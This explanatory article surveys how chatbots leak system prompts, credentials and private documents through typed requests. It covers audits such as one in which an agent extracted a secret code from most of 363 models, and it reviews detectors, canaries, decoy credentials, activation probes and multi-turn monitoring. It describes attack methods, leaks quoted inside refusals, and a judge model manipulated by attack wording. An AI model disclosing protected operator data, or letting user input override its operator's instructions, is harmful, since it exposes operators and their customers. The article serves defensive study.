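# Monitoring chatbot conversations for prompt-based extraction: detection, deterrence and privacy

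## What can be extracted, and who is in a position to watch

Prompt-based extraction means getting protected information out of a language model by typing to it, without breaking into the computers it runs on. Anyone with a chat window can try it. The target may be the hidden instructions behind a shop's chatbot, a password that a developer carelessly left in them, or the private reasoning of an expensive model. Companies that run these systems can monitor conversations for such attempts, using software or human readers. Monitoring also reduces the privacy of users, nearly all of whom are doing nothing wrong.

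### One stream of text

An application usually sends a model more than what the user typed. The operator, the business or developer that builds the application, writes a system prompt, which contains hidden instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. These might set the chatbot's name and manner, the subjects it should decline and the tools it can use. When the user asks a question, the application may also fetch relevant documents, such as a returns policy. It then sends the model the system prompt, any documents, the conversation so far and the new message together.

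Labels in this text mark which parts came from the operator, the user or a tool, but the model processes labels and contents as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes the labels as conventions, not backed by any separation in the model's architecture. A model has to learn from training that the operator's instructions outrank the user's, and that the user's outrank anything in a retrieved document. Researchers call this ranking the instruction hierarchy. Earlier work by Wallace and colleagues showed that training on conflicting instructions strengthens the hierarchy, but it remains a tendency, and a request unlike those in the training data can defeat it.

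A user can get a model to repeat protected text because that text is already in the model's input, and any reply may copy from it. An instruction never to reveal a password is also just part of the input, and the user's request can override it.

### What people try to get

System prompts are the most familiar target. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues point to public collections on GitHub, the code-sharing site, of system prompts that strangers extracted from more than thirty AI products. They also cite a study of 14,904 custom GPTs (chatbots that people configure inside ChatGPT) in which 92.2% were vulnerable to system prompt extraction. The loss is often slight, since many system prompts contain little beyond tone and house rules.

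The harm from a leaked prompt depends on what the operator put into it. The most serious leaks include credentials that work, such as a password to the customer database. Tool descriptions are less sensitive, but they can still help an attacker. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a training page from a security vendor, describes an attacker who obtains only the names and parameters of the tools a model can call. No password has leaked, but the attacker now knows which tools to target in the next attempt.

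Private documents become a target once an application retrieves them. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues list a 2024 case in which a message planted in a public Slack channel caused the Slack AI assistant to leak data from private channels. In such a case, the attacker doesn't need to interact with the model directly.

Two further targets belong to the provider, the company that runs the model. One is protected reasoning, the working that a model writes before its answer and that the provider withholds from users in full. The other is the model's ability, which a competitor can copy by training another model on its outputs, a method called distillation. No single reply needs to contain a secret, because the competitor relies on a large number of answers, which it may gather through thousands of accounts.

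Extraction overlaps with two other kinds of misuse, prompt injection and jailbreaking. Prompt injection is any input that gets the model to carry out a task other than the one the operator set, even if the new task is harmless. For example, a chatbot meant to summarise a book might write out a cheesecake recipe instead. Jailbreaking tries to get output that the model's safety training is meant to prevent, such as instructions for violence. Extraction tries to get the model to disclose information. It often uses an injection, though a distiller may ask only ordinary questions. These differences matter when choosing a detector, an automatic check that marks a message, reply, conversation or account as suspicious. A detector that looks for harmful content will probably miss a leaked system prompt, because the leaked text is usually bland.

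### The Nevan audit

The broadest test of how models respond to such requests is Nevan, an audit by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues. By their count, earlier studies of this type covered between two and ten models. They used the text models available on 6 October 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. After they removed duplicate entries, 363 models remained.

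Every model received the same short system prompt, which contained a random 16-character code and an instruction not to reveal it to anyone in any form and to refuse politely if asked. An AI agent (the OpenCode software running on the DeepSeek V4.1 Flash model) wrote to each model as an ordinary user would, while a human researcher steered the agent. An attempt succeeded only if the reply contained the exact code. The test software blanked out the code before the agent saw the reply, so the agent could not carry it from one model to the next.

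Of the 363 models, 296 revealed the code and 50 did not. The team could not test the remaining 17, for reasons such as audio-only output or an age check. The code was therefore extracted from 82% of the catalogue, or 86% of the models tested. Ready-made techniques worked on 234 of the 296. The agent extracted the code from another 59 while running unattended for about five and a half hours.

The length of the successful conversations may be more useful for planning monitoring than the headline figure. The team also captured the code from four models released after the catalogue closed, bringing the total to 300 successes, at least 272 of which took a single user message. In those cases, a detector that relies on suspicion building over a conversation would have had only one message to work with. When the researcher steered the agent through the models that had resisted, the logged attempts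 came to roughly 2,700 conversations, with one further success. An attacker that persistent leaves many failed attempts to find, provided somebody keeps the records and can link them.

The fifty models that did not reveal the code include several of the newest flagships, among them GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. But newer models were not reliably more resistant. GPT-5 did not reveal the code, but its successor GPT-5.4 did, as did Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3.

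Zoppi Serpa and colleagues caution that the code had no meaning, and that a model might treat a credit card number differently. They used one attacker and did not repeat their attempts systematically, so their results have no margins of error. A model that did not reveal the code in these attempts may reveal it in others. The counts cannot be used to rank the techniques, because each model was removed from the queue once it revealed the code. Requests involving French account for 119 of the 300 successes, but French was the first language the agent tried. The researchers did not count partial or encoded leaks.

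The audit tested models without the defences an operator might add, such as a filter on replies or someone ready to close an attacker's account. Its result therefore shows how many models will leak at least once under determined pressure, but not how often an attempt succeeds against a monitored service.

*Just Ask* (2026), a study that used AI coding agents to extract system prompts from leading models, concludes that prompt secrecy is not achievable with current technology. Nevan does not quite establish that, because fifty models still resisted extraction. Even so, an operator would be unwise to put a password in a system prompt on the assumption that its model is one of those fifty.

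### Designing as if the prompt were public

The standard advice to operators starts from the same assumption. It comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), whose lists of common software risks many security teams use as checklists. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* tells developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. It says they should keep credentials and connection strings in systems the model does not directly access, and check permissions in ordinary, deterministic code outside the model.

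Suppose a bank's chatbot has a system prompt that sets the daily transaction limit at $5,000, and nothing else enforces the limit. In OWASP's view, a leak of the prompt would expose a more serious mistake, which is relying on a language model to enforce the limit. OWASP adds that users can work out many of a chatbot's rules without seeing their wording, by using the chatbot and noting what it refuses to do. This method produces no leaked text for a detector to find.

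OWASP (2026) published its current edition on 3 August 2026. It renames the category "hidden context exposure", as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* records, and extends it to any context not meant for users that an attacker can read back. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, gives tool schemas and policy information as examples. The advice is still that developers should assume outsiders can discover hidden context, and should store no tokens or credentials there.

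An operator who keeps sensitive material out of users' reach has much less to fear from extraction, and therefore less need to read their conversations. Monitoring then has to be justified by the material that cannot be kept out of reach. For example, a chatbot that answers from private documents must have those documents in its context, and a provider that sells a model's answers must show them to its customers.

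### Who sees what

Messages and replies from every application that uses a model pass through the provider's machines, so only the provider could notice the same odd request arriving through many unrelated applications. But it knows less about each application than the operator does. It may not be able to tell which sentences of a system prompt the operator considers confidential, and an operator's thousands of users may look to it like a single customer. Contracts and retention rules also limit what it keeps.

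The operator, by contrast, wrote the system prompt, knows which documents each user is entitled to read, and usually has its own user accounts, but it must generally arrange its own record of what those users typed. When Anthropic extended its Compliance API, through which customers retrieve records, to its developer platform, Anthropic's *Audit Claude Platform activity with the Compliance API* (2026) described the product as audit logs of user activity and configuration changes across the customer's organisation. Such logs help establish who changed a setting, but they do not replace a transcript of what a member of the public asked the operator's chatbot. Enkrypt AI's *OpenAI Compliance API* reports that OpenAI's compliance logs for ChatGPT Enterprise leave out traffic from applications that a company's developers build on OpenAI's API. Enkrypt AI recommends checks in the path of each request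 instead. It sells such checks, but the gap in the logs exists regardless of its commercial interest.

An employer that buys chatbot accounts for its staff has a third view of conversations. How much an administrator (here, anyone at a provider, operator or employer with authority to inspect logged conversations) can see depends on which record they open. According to Anthropic's *Access audit logs*, the exported audit log gives only the identifiers of chats, not their titles or contents. It shows which account did something and when. The organisation's "Primary Owner" can obtain the chats themselves through a separate data export.

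According to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*, the API lets an organisation's own software collect activity events, chat data and file contents, and in a Claude Enterprise organisation only the Primary Owner can switch it on. Anthropic's list of integrations adds sessions from Claude Code, its programming tool, and from Cowork, both in beta. In its developer documentation, Anthropic calls the audit log "significantly narrower" and recommends the Compliance API for continuous use. With only the audit log, a company can count its employees' chats but cannot tell whether any of them was an extraction attempt.

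OpenAI's arrangements for business and university customers are similar. *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* lists time-stamped conversations, uploaded files and the chatbot's stored memories about users among the records open to workspace owners. According to OpenAI's help pages, customers can connect the logs to security-monitoring and data-loss tools. A user can lock a chat behind a PIN to keep out other people who use the account, but OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* confirms that messages from locked chats still appear in the logs, where the employer can read them.

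### From a record to a response

Monitoring involves the same steps whoever does it. A system records the conversation, and a detector examines it and flags anything suspicious. The flag raises an alert, and a human reviewer reads the conversation to decide whether something is wrong. Someone then responds, perhaps by replacing a password, suspending an account or dismissing the alert as a mistake. Each step depends on the one before, so even an excellent detector cannot detect anything in conversations that nobody recorded, and an alert has no effect unless someone opens it.

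This chain mainly detects extraction rather than preventing it. Keeping the password out of the prompt prevents its loss, and so does a filter that stops a reply before the user sees it. An alert that a reviewer reads the next morning is too late to prevent a leak overnight, although it may allow the operator to change the password before anyone uses it. Deterrence means that people make fewer attempts because they expect to be caught or punished. A service can block every attempt without deterring anybody, so a count of blocked attempts is not evidence of deterrence.

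Three measures describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of real extraction attempts that it marks. The false positive rate is the share of innocent items that it marks by mistake. Precision is the share of marked items that are real attempts. Take an invented week in which a service handles 10,020 conversations, 20 of them extraction attempts:

| | Marked | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
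| Extraction attempts | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Innocent conversations | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is 18 out of 20, or 90%, and the false positive rate is 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. But precision is only 18 out of 118, about 15%, so a reviewer who works through the alerts will read the conversations of five or six innocent people for every real attempt.

Precision is low because extraction attempts are rare. With 200 attempts among the same 10,000 innocent conversations, the same detector would have a precision of 64%; with two attempts, it would be about 2%. A vendor's precision figure from a test set in which half the items are attacks is therefore a poor guide to precision in a live service. Recall is hard to measure in live traffic because computing it requires the number of attempts the detector missed, and those attempts raised no alert.

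## Checking each message and each reply

Most successful extractions in the Nevan audit took a single message, so a detector that checks one exchange at a time is useful. It can examine the message before the model receives it or the reply before the user sees it. With enough access, it can also examine what happens inside the model in between.

### Scoring the user's message

The usual check on incoming messages is a classifier, a small language model trained on labelled examples to tell attacks from ordinary requests. The classifier gives each message a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of an attack, and the software marks every message whose score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also the false positive rate.

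Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, measured this trade-off in three open-source tools called LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff. They built a document-reading chatbot on GPT-3.5-turbo and assembled 11,000 messages that reliably made it reveal its system prompt. They then added 1,000 ordinary requests. LLM Guard and Vigil ran the same classifier, made by the company Protect AI, at different thresholds:

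| Tool | Threshold | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 0.92 | 99.9% | 12.7% |
| Vigil | 0.98 | 98.6% | 5.0% |
| Vigil | 0.999 | 96.8% | 1.4% |

Raising the threshold from its lowest value to its highest cut false alarms by almost 90% and recall by about three percentage points. Operators using LLM Guard cannot change the threshold, because its developers fixed it in the code. They can set LLM Guard to score each sentence separately instead of the whole message, which raised recall to 100% and the false positive rate to 15.7%.

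These results probably overstate the classifier's accuracy. The attacks were of well-known types and worked on a model that is now old. Only about 2% of them succeeded against GPT-4o and 19% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, ran an input filter on attacks from public benchmarks. It detected 60% of them and wrongly flagged 15% of innocent prompts. The two tests used different filters and attacks, so they aren't directly comparable, but an operator shouldn't expect 99% recall in practice.

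Vigil and Rebuff also include simpler checks. Vigil's pattern rules look for particular phrases and found only 24.8% of the attacks, partly because some attacks used a synonym missing from the rules. Similarity search works better. It converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and flags any message whose embedding is close to that of a stored attack. Rebuff's version reached 87.5% recall with a false positive rate of 0.7%. It caught 71.8% of plain requests with disguised spelling, and 99.7% after Gakh and Bahsi added disguised examples to the store. Similarity search is therefore best at recognising attacks that resemble those already recorded.

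Rebuff can also use a general-purpose language model as a judge to score the message. With GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge, it flagged about half of the innocent requests. With GPT-4o, it flagged 2.1% of them and caught 86.8% of attacks. But an attacker's message can manipulate the judge that reads it. Gakh and Bahsi added wording to their attacks that led the judge to score a harmless sentence instead, and this worked on GPT-4o too. They blame the way Rebuff inserts the user's message into the judge's prompt, which a better model wouldn't fix.

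The rule for combining checks also matters. Vigil raises an alarm when both the classifier and the similarity search mark a message, or when one of its other checks does. It produced no false alarms in 1,000 innocent requests, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, but recall fell to 83.8%. Rebuff raises an alarm when any single check marks a message. With Gakh and Bahsi's improvements, it reached 98.1% recall and a false positive rate of 3.4%. Their own combination kept that recall and lowered the false positive rate to 1.6%. However, they tuned several thresholds on the same messages they used to score it, so it may do worse on new ones.

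All these checks apply to one message at a time, and *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) argues that they can miss an extraction attempt spread over several queries.

### Comparing the reply with the protected text

An operator who checks replies rather than messages has the advantage of knowing what text to look for. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2025) proposes a filter that replaces a reply with a stock refusal if it contains the whole system prompt or any unbroken passage of the prompt longer than a set threshold.

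A bookshop's chatbot might have this system prompt: "You are Pip, the assistant for Harbour Books. Recommend only titles in stock. Never offer a discount above 15 percent." In this example, the threshold is six words, and the comparison ignores capitals and punctuation.

| Reply | Longest shared passage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "My instructions say: never offer a discount above 15 percent." | 7 words | Withheld |
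| "I can recommend only titles in stock, so here are three." | 5 words | Shown |
| "Fifteen percent off is the most I can do." | 1 word | Shown |

With a threshold of four words, the filter would withhold both the first reply, which is a leak, and the second, which is an ordinary answer. The third reply reveals the discount rule, but the filter would let it through at any workable threshold. Exact matching generally fails to catch protected text that has been reworded or otherwise transformed.

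Das and colleagues tested the filter on five models, using three attacks and three collections of system prompts. On Llama-3, it cut the success rate of one attack on short prompts from 99% to 0.16%. On Gemma-2, between 65% and 75% of attacks succeeded when the model was only instructed to keep the prompt secret, compared with zero to 21% with the filter, depending on the attack and the collection. The filter works even when the model ignores its instructions, because ordinary code compares the reply with the system prompt after the model has finished.

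The filter was weakest on the collection of very short prompts, where one attack on Llama-3 still succeeded 32% of the time, down from 67%. This is probably because a short prompt contains few long passages to match. If the bookshop's prompt were only its first sentence, the reply "I am Pip, the assistant for Harbour Books" would reveal all of it. But the longest shared passage would be exactly six words, so the filter would show the reply.

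Operators can draw only limited conclusions from this test. Das and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the reply was nearly identical in meaning to the entire prompt (a similarity score of at least 0.9), so a reply that disclosed one important sentence from a long prompt would usually not count. They also don't report what threshold the filter used or how often it withheld innocent replies, so its effect on ordinary users is unknown.

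Other output checks avoid string matching. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) describes PromptKeeper, which applies a statistical test to each reply. It averages the log probability a language model assigns to each token in the reply and compares the result with the averages for replies to ordinary tasks. An unusual average counts as evidence of a leak. In principle this could catch a leak with no long copied passage, but the operator needs token probabilities, which not every provider supplies.

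### Canaries

A canary is a unique marker that the operator puts in the protected text. Searching each reply for this marker takes less computing time than comparing the reply with a long system prompt. Vigil generates a new random string of 16 characters for each conversation, encloses it in punctuation marks and places it before the system prompt. An ordinary reply will almost never contain such a string by chance, so false alarms should be rare.

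In Gakh and Bahsi's test, however, Vigil's canary detected none of the 11,000 leaks, and Rebuff's, in its default form, detected at most about 1% in any class of attack. They failed because the chatbot revealed its system prompt but left out the marker. Gakh and Bahsi suspect that the model didn't treat the marker as part of its instructions. The punctuation around Vigil's marker also resembles the symbols used for comments in code, which may have made the model more likely to skip it. Moving the marker into the middle of the prompt didn't change Vigil's detection rate and improved Rebuff's only slightly.

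They had more success when they added a line to the end of the system prompt that called the marker a secret and told the model to include it only if someone asked for its instructions. Rebuff's canary then detected 41% of plain requests for the prompt and 94% of one combined type of attack. This version relies on the model obeying the operator while an attacker tries to override the operator's instructions. All of these tests used GPT-3.5-turbo, and a newer model might copy the marker more or less often.

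Before relying on a canary, an operator should extract its own system prompt in a test and see whether the marker appears. Without that test, a month with no canary alarms is weak evidence that nothing leaked.

### Decoy credentials

A canary can also be something an attacker wants. Chauhan and Revankar plant decoy credentials, or honeytokens, in the text the model can read, and keep the real ones in a separate store held by the software that runs the tools. If a decoy appears in a reply, the model has disclosed something it should have withheld, but the leak does the operator no harm because the credential is fake.

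The decoys have to look real, because an attacker could discard strings with the wrong length or prefix. Chauhan and Revankar therefore count how often one character follows another in each type of credential and generate decoys from those counts. They add random noise to the counts so that no single real credential influences the decoys much.

They also give a simple formula for the chance of catching an attacker. Let *m* be the number of real credentials visible to the model and *k* the number of decoys. Let β be the share of leaked decoys that the text detector misses. If the attacker takes one credential at random, then:

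chance of detection = *k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − β)

With two real credentials, eight decoys and a miss rate of 1%, the chance is 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79%. With sixteen decoys it rises to 88%. If the operator follows OWASP's advice and keeps every real credential out of the model's context, *m* is zero and the chance is 99%.

The formula assumes that the attacker cannot tell which credentials are real. A note beside one of them naming the database it opens would break that assumption. It also covers only attackers who take a credential. The canary text detector alone caught 30% of benchmark attacks and raised no false alarms on 1,000 ordinary prompts. A decoy alarm is therefore strong evidence of a leak, but many attacks will never trigger one.

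### Reading the model's activations

Text checks use only a model's input and output. Inside the model, text passes through a stack of layers, each of which represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. Chauhan and Revankar built one that checks for signs of credential theft before the model starts its reply.

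The probe reads positions at the very end of the prompt because, in models of this type, a token's activations can reflect earlier tokens but not later ones. If a password comes near the start of the context and the request for it comes at the end, the activations at the password contain no information about the request, but activations at the end can reflect both.

In each of the last quarter of the layers, the probe averages the activations at those positions and measures how unusual the average is. Chauhan and Revankar first recorded activations for 500 ordinary prompts. Write *z*ⱼ for the *j*th number in the new average, and μⱼ and σⱼ for the mean and standard deviation of that number across the ordinary prompts. Apart from a small constant that stabilises the calculation, the distance is:

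*D* = √ Σⱼ ((*z*ⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ)²

A prompt that resembles ordinary traffic has a small *D*. A small neural network with fewer than 10,000 parameters combines the distances from the different layers into one score.

On the 7-billion-parameter version of the Qwen-2.5 model, the probe ranked a random attack above a random innocent prompt 99.8% of the time, compared with 73% for simple string matching on the replies and 90% for a check on similarity of meaning. The probe had its clearest advantage when the attacker asked for the credential in encoded form, because the encoding hides the credential in the reply but doesn't change the activations before it. On a wider set of benchmark attacks, the probe alone detected 88%, with a false positive rate of 1.5%. The full prototype, which adds decoys and other checks, detected 94%, with a false positive rate of 1.8%. A version without the probe, for models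 whose internals the operator can't access, detected 71%, with a false positive rate of 0.8%.

Chauhan and Revankar describe these as controlled laboratory results and call for independent replication. They knew where the credentials were in each prompt, which a monitor may not know in practice. They also trained the probe to separate innocent prompts from credential-seeking ones, so it may partly be detecting suspicious requests rather than the model's use of a credential. The prototype doesn't inspect the arguments a model passes to its tools, where agents often use credentials. The test of leaks spread over several turns used only 50 synthetic conversations, too few for a reliable detection rate.

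### Refusals that contain the secret

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, found that a model's refusal can still leak protected information, so sending reviewers only the replies in which the model complied would miss many leaks. They gave models a trade document with protected fields, told them not to disclose those fields, and then used adversarial requests to try to extract them. They tested nine configurations, ranging from GPT-6 Astra to a small Qwen model running locally.

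In 52 of 895 adversarial trials, the model's final answer contained a protected value. In 27 of those 52, the model refused the request but quoted the value in its refusal, as in this invented example: "I'm sorry, but I can't reveal that the buyer is Norwood Imports." In the other 25, it complied. Lee and Lee's trials were a clean rerun of an earlier experiment in which some models had received stray background information. In that experiment, 24 of 39 leaks were refusals.

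Three of the nine configurations never leaked, and most leaks came from a few of the others, so the overall leak rate of about 6% is not a good estimate for any particular model.

Exact matching is well suited to finding a protected value quoted in a refusal, but the overlap rule alone would miss it because a company name or an account number is shorter than any sensible threshold for shared passages. An operator therefore also needs a list of short protected values and should search every reply for them, including refusals.

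Some leaks involve no attack. In a related experiment by Lee and Lee, models included a protected value in 5 of 220 answers to ordinary requests that hadn't asked for one. All five came from the small Qwen model. A classifier on incoming messages could not have prevented these leaks, because the messages contained no attack to detect.

Lee and Lee also tried removing the protected fields before the document reached the model. None of the 439 answers then leaked a value, and 219 of 220 ordinary requests still succeeded. Where removal works, it is better than any detector, but the software finds protected values by field name. When a value appeared elsewhere, such as in a free-text description, it still reached the model in all seven cases they could measure. Real documents often contain free text, so it is still useful to check the reply even after removing the protected fields.

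### Secrets that show through in a story

A model can also give a secret away without stating it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared. When the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

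To measure this, Holtzman and West showed a model two stories written with different secrets and asked which one went with a given word. Random guessing would be right half the time. Llama 4 was right 79% of the time on its own stories, and Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time on its own. Opus scored 87% on DeepSeek V3.2's stories, better than DeepSeek itself, so a model doesn't have to recognise its own habits to do this. In a harder test with no word supplied, Opus named its own secret within 20 guesses in 14 of 30 trials.

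Telling the models to avoid every theme connected with the secret word changed the leak but did not remove it. When the word was "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives too fast. The reader now tended to choose the wrong story, and accuracy on Opus's stories fell to 25%. A score that far below 50% is still informative, because reversing the reader's choices would make most of them right. But that information is hard to use in practice. When Holtzman and West told the reader to look for signs of avoidance, accuracy reached only 60% for Opus and stayed below 50% for most of the other models.

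Leakage of this type depends on how much freedom the model has and how large it is. Short jokes leaked nothing, because models told the same few stock jokes whatever the secret was. Five-paragraph essays showed clear leakage only for Llama 4. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage in their stories, while a 70-billion-parameter version reached 84%.

These experiments used single words and mostly creative writing, so they don't show how much a normal business chatbot leaks. The main test also gave the reader a shortlist that included the right word, which a real extractor may not have. The risk is greater for meaningful facts than for random passwords, which have no theme that could show up in a story. For example, a company's shortage of cash might affect the wording of a report on another subject. String matching cannot catch this because the reply contains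 no protected string.

Holtzman and West tried to prevent the leak by telling the model to concentrate on a different word. For Llama 4, identification of the real secret fell to 51%, about chance, but the substitute word leaked instead. The instruction didn't help with Claude Sonnet 4.6. An operator worried about this type of leak would do better to keep the secret out of the model's context or restrict the model to short, structured answers.

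### Access and best use

An operator that rents a closed model can run most of these checks itself, but generally only the provider can run an activation probe. The added delay is a smaller obstacle. In Chauhan and Revankar's measurements, the input filter added 120 milliseconds to each exchange, the output filter 50, the canary search 2 and the probe 1. To prevent a leak, an output check must also examine text before users see it, so the reply may no longer appear word by word.

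| Check | What it needs access to | Leak it is best at catching |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The user's message | Familiar types of extraction request, before the model replies |
| Similarity search | The message and a store of past attacks | Close variants of recorded attacks |
| Overlap filter | The reply and the system prompt | Long passages copied word for word |
| Search for listed values | The reply and a list of protected values | Short secrets quoted exactly, including in refusals |
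| Likelihood test | The reply, token probabilities and a sample of ordinary replies | Possibly, leaks with no long copied passage |
| Canary | The reply and control of the system prompt | Copying of the whole prompt, if the model includes the marker |
| Decoy credentials | The reply and control of the model's context | Theft of credentials by someone who cannot tell real from false |
| Activation probe | The model's internal activations | Attempts to obtain credentials in encoded form |

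## Spotting an extraction attempt spread over a conversation

A user can learn a protected fact without asking for it. Suppose the bookshop's chatbot follows its hidden rule never to offer a discount above 15 percent. A customer asks for 20 percent off and is refused, asks for 10 and gets it, then asks for 16 and is refused, and finally asks for 15 and gets it. Those four requests reveal the limit exactly, but a detector would find nothing to flag in any single exchange.

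But a customer who only wants a cheaper book might send the same four messages. Though a conversation contains more evidence than any single message, innocent people also repeat themselves, rephrase and follow up.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, describe conversations that break a policy even though every exchange scores below the threshold of a single-message check. A score that takes account of earlier turns exceeds its own threshold. In one type of violation, which they call aggregation leakage, a model refuses a direct request for a protected detail but reveals several related details over many turns, and the user can infer the rest.

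Chatbots that answer from private documents are especially exposed to gradual extraction, because each answer may be one the chatbot is supposed to give. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) models the attacker as someone who sends queries over many rounds and pools the answers. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) describes rebuilding a paragraph a word or a line at a time.

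Simply repeating the request can also work. In *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions*, Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) made two extraction attempts per conversation on ten models. The first succeeded 17.7% of the time on average and the second 86.2%. For GPT-4, the rate rose from 1.6% to 99.9%. These models are long out of date. The second message also openly repeated the demand, so a classifier that checks each message separately might have caught it.

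Extraction often takes fewer turns on more recent models. In *Just Ask*, it took a single request on 33 of 41 models. The 12 closed models took 4.8 turns on average, and one sequence ran to 11. Conversation-level detection therefore matters most for the better-defended models, and it may have only a few messages to work with.

### How AdvGuard groups a user's queries

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* presents AdvGuard, a detector for attempts to extract system prompts over many queries. It runs in front of the model and uses only the user's queries and a session identifier. Without access to the system prompt or the replies, it can detect behaviour typical of extraction but not whether anything leaked.

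A single-message classifier checks each query first and blocks it if the score exceeds 0.8. AdvGuard converts each query that passes into an embedding and compares it with the earlier queries in the session. For two embeddings **a** and **b**, the measure is cosine similarity:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

A value of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction, and unrelated queries usually score much lower. AdvGuard finds the most similar earlier query and links the new one to it if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it leaves the new query unlinked. The links form a similarity graph, in which queries connected directly or through other queries make up a group. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) had used the same linking rule to catch people probing a classifier for inputs that would fool it.

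Linking each query to only one predecessor keeps the groups sparse. When the AdvGuard team linked queries to their three closest neighbours instead, the false positive rate on a set of maths questions rose from 3.4% to 16.35%, and processing took about three times as long.

AdvGuard sets the threshold using 10,000 benign queries on varied subjects. It calculates each query's similarity to its second-closest neighbour in the collection and takes the 80th percentile of those values. When the threshold was set at the 95th percentile instead, recall fell from 99% to 81% because related attack queries were no longer linked.

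Each group receives a score, which is the sum of the similarities on its links. The score rises as the group grows and as its queries become more alike. AdvGuard then applies Grubbs' test, a standard statistical test for a single outlier:

*G* = (largest score − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose a session has five small groups that each score 1 and one large group that scores 25. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 9.8, so *G* is 20 / 9.8, or 2.04. AdvGuard uses the 1% significance level, where the critical value for six groups is about 1.94. *G* exceeds this, so the large group counts as an outlier and goes on to the next stage.

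The test adapts to each session, which reduces false alarms. On WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, its false positive rate was 6.7%, compared with 49.6% for a fixed cutoff on the same score. But the test needs other groups for comparison. With three groups, even a very large score barely reaches the critical value, and with one group there is no standard deviation to divide by. The paper doesn't explain how AdvGuard handles a session devoted entirely to extraction.

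### Same score, different shape

A group's score ignores how its links are arranged. Take five queries, A to E, joined by four links that each have a similarity of 0.8:

| | Chain | Star |
|---|---|---|
| Links | A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E | A–B, A–C, A–D, A–E |
| Score | 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 | 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Links that share a query | 3 pairs | All 6 pairs |
| Line graph | A path of four points | Four points, each connected to all the others |

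Queries form a chain when each most resembles the one just before it, and a star when the user keeps returning to the same starting point. AdvGuard shows the difference with a line graph, in which every link between queries becomes a point and two points connect if their links share a query. In a chain of queries A, B, C and D, A–B connects to B–C but not to C–D. In a star centred on A, every link includes A, so every point connects to every other.

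Neither shape proves bad intent. A writer polishing a paragraph could produce a chain, and a teacher asking for variants of one exercise could produce a star. But if attacks and ordinary work tend to differ in shape, a classifier can use that difference, which the score doesn't capture.

AdvGuard's classifier is a graph convolutional network. It starts with the similarity value at each point of the line graph, and each of its three layers combines a point's values with those of its neighbours. It then averages over all the points and classifies the group as extraction or benign. If it detects extraction, AdvGuard refuses all further queries in the session. The network receives only the strength and arrangement of the links, not the words of the queries.

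In the team's tests, the network mainly reduced false alarms. Grubbs' test alone had 100% recall on three collections of conversations. Adding the network kept recall at 100% and cut the false positive rate from 6.7% to 3.2% on WildChat and from 3.5% to zero on ChatAlpaca. The rate on OASST1 was already zero.

The paper also reports a larger gap between a network without the connections, which classified only 40% of cases correctly, and the full network, which classified nearly 100% correctly. The 40% figure is questionable because, with two categories, always guessing the more common one would be right at least half the time.

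### Results on mixed traffic

The team took attack queries from four published methods. The method of Zhang and colleagues rewords extraction requests, PromptFuzz mutates existing prompts, PLeak optimises queries on a substitute model, and LeakAgent trains an attacking agent by reinforcement learning. They mixed one attack query with every nine innocent ones, drawn in turn from five collections that included maths problems, film-review sentences and general instructions. For comparison they ran LLM Guard and PromptGuard, a single-message classifier from Meta. The ranges cover the five collections:

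| | PromptGuard | LLM Guard | AdvGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: Zhang and colleagues | 94.5–96.9% | 92.0–96.4% | 91.1–100% |
| Recall: PromptFuzz | 91.0–94.7% | 92.8–94.5% | 93.3–99.9% |
| Recall: PLeak | 56.7–57.4% | 77.3–78.5% | 94.4–98.7% |
| Recall: LeakAgent | 34.9–35.5% | 71.3–72.4% | 94.1–99.5% |
| False positive rate, all attacks | 3.4–12.5% | 0.7–7.0% | 0–3.4% |

AdvGuard's advantage is large on LeakAgent and PLeak and small elsewhere. On two of the five collections, both single-message tools detected slightly more of the attacks by Zhang and colleagues' method than AdvGuard did. The comparison also favours AdvGuard, because the team had trained it on extraction attempts and used the other tools as released.

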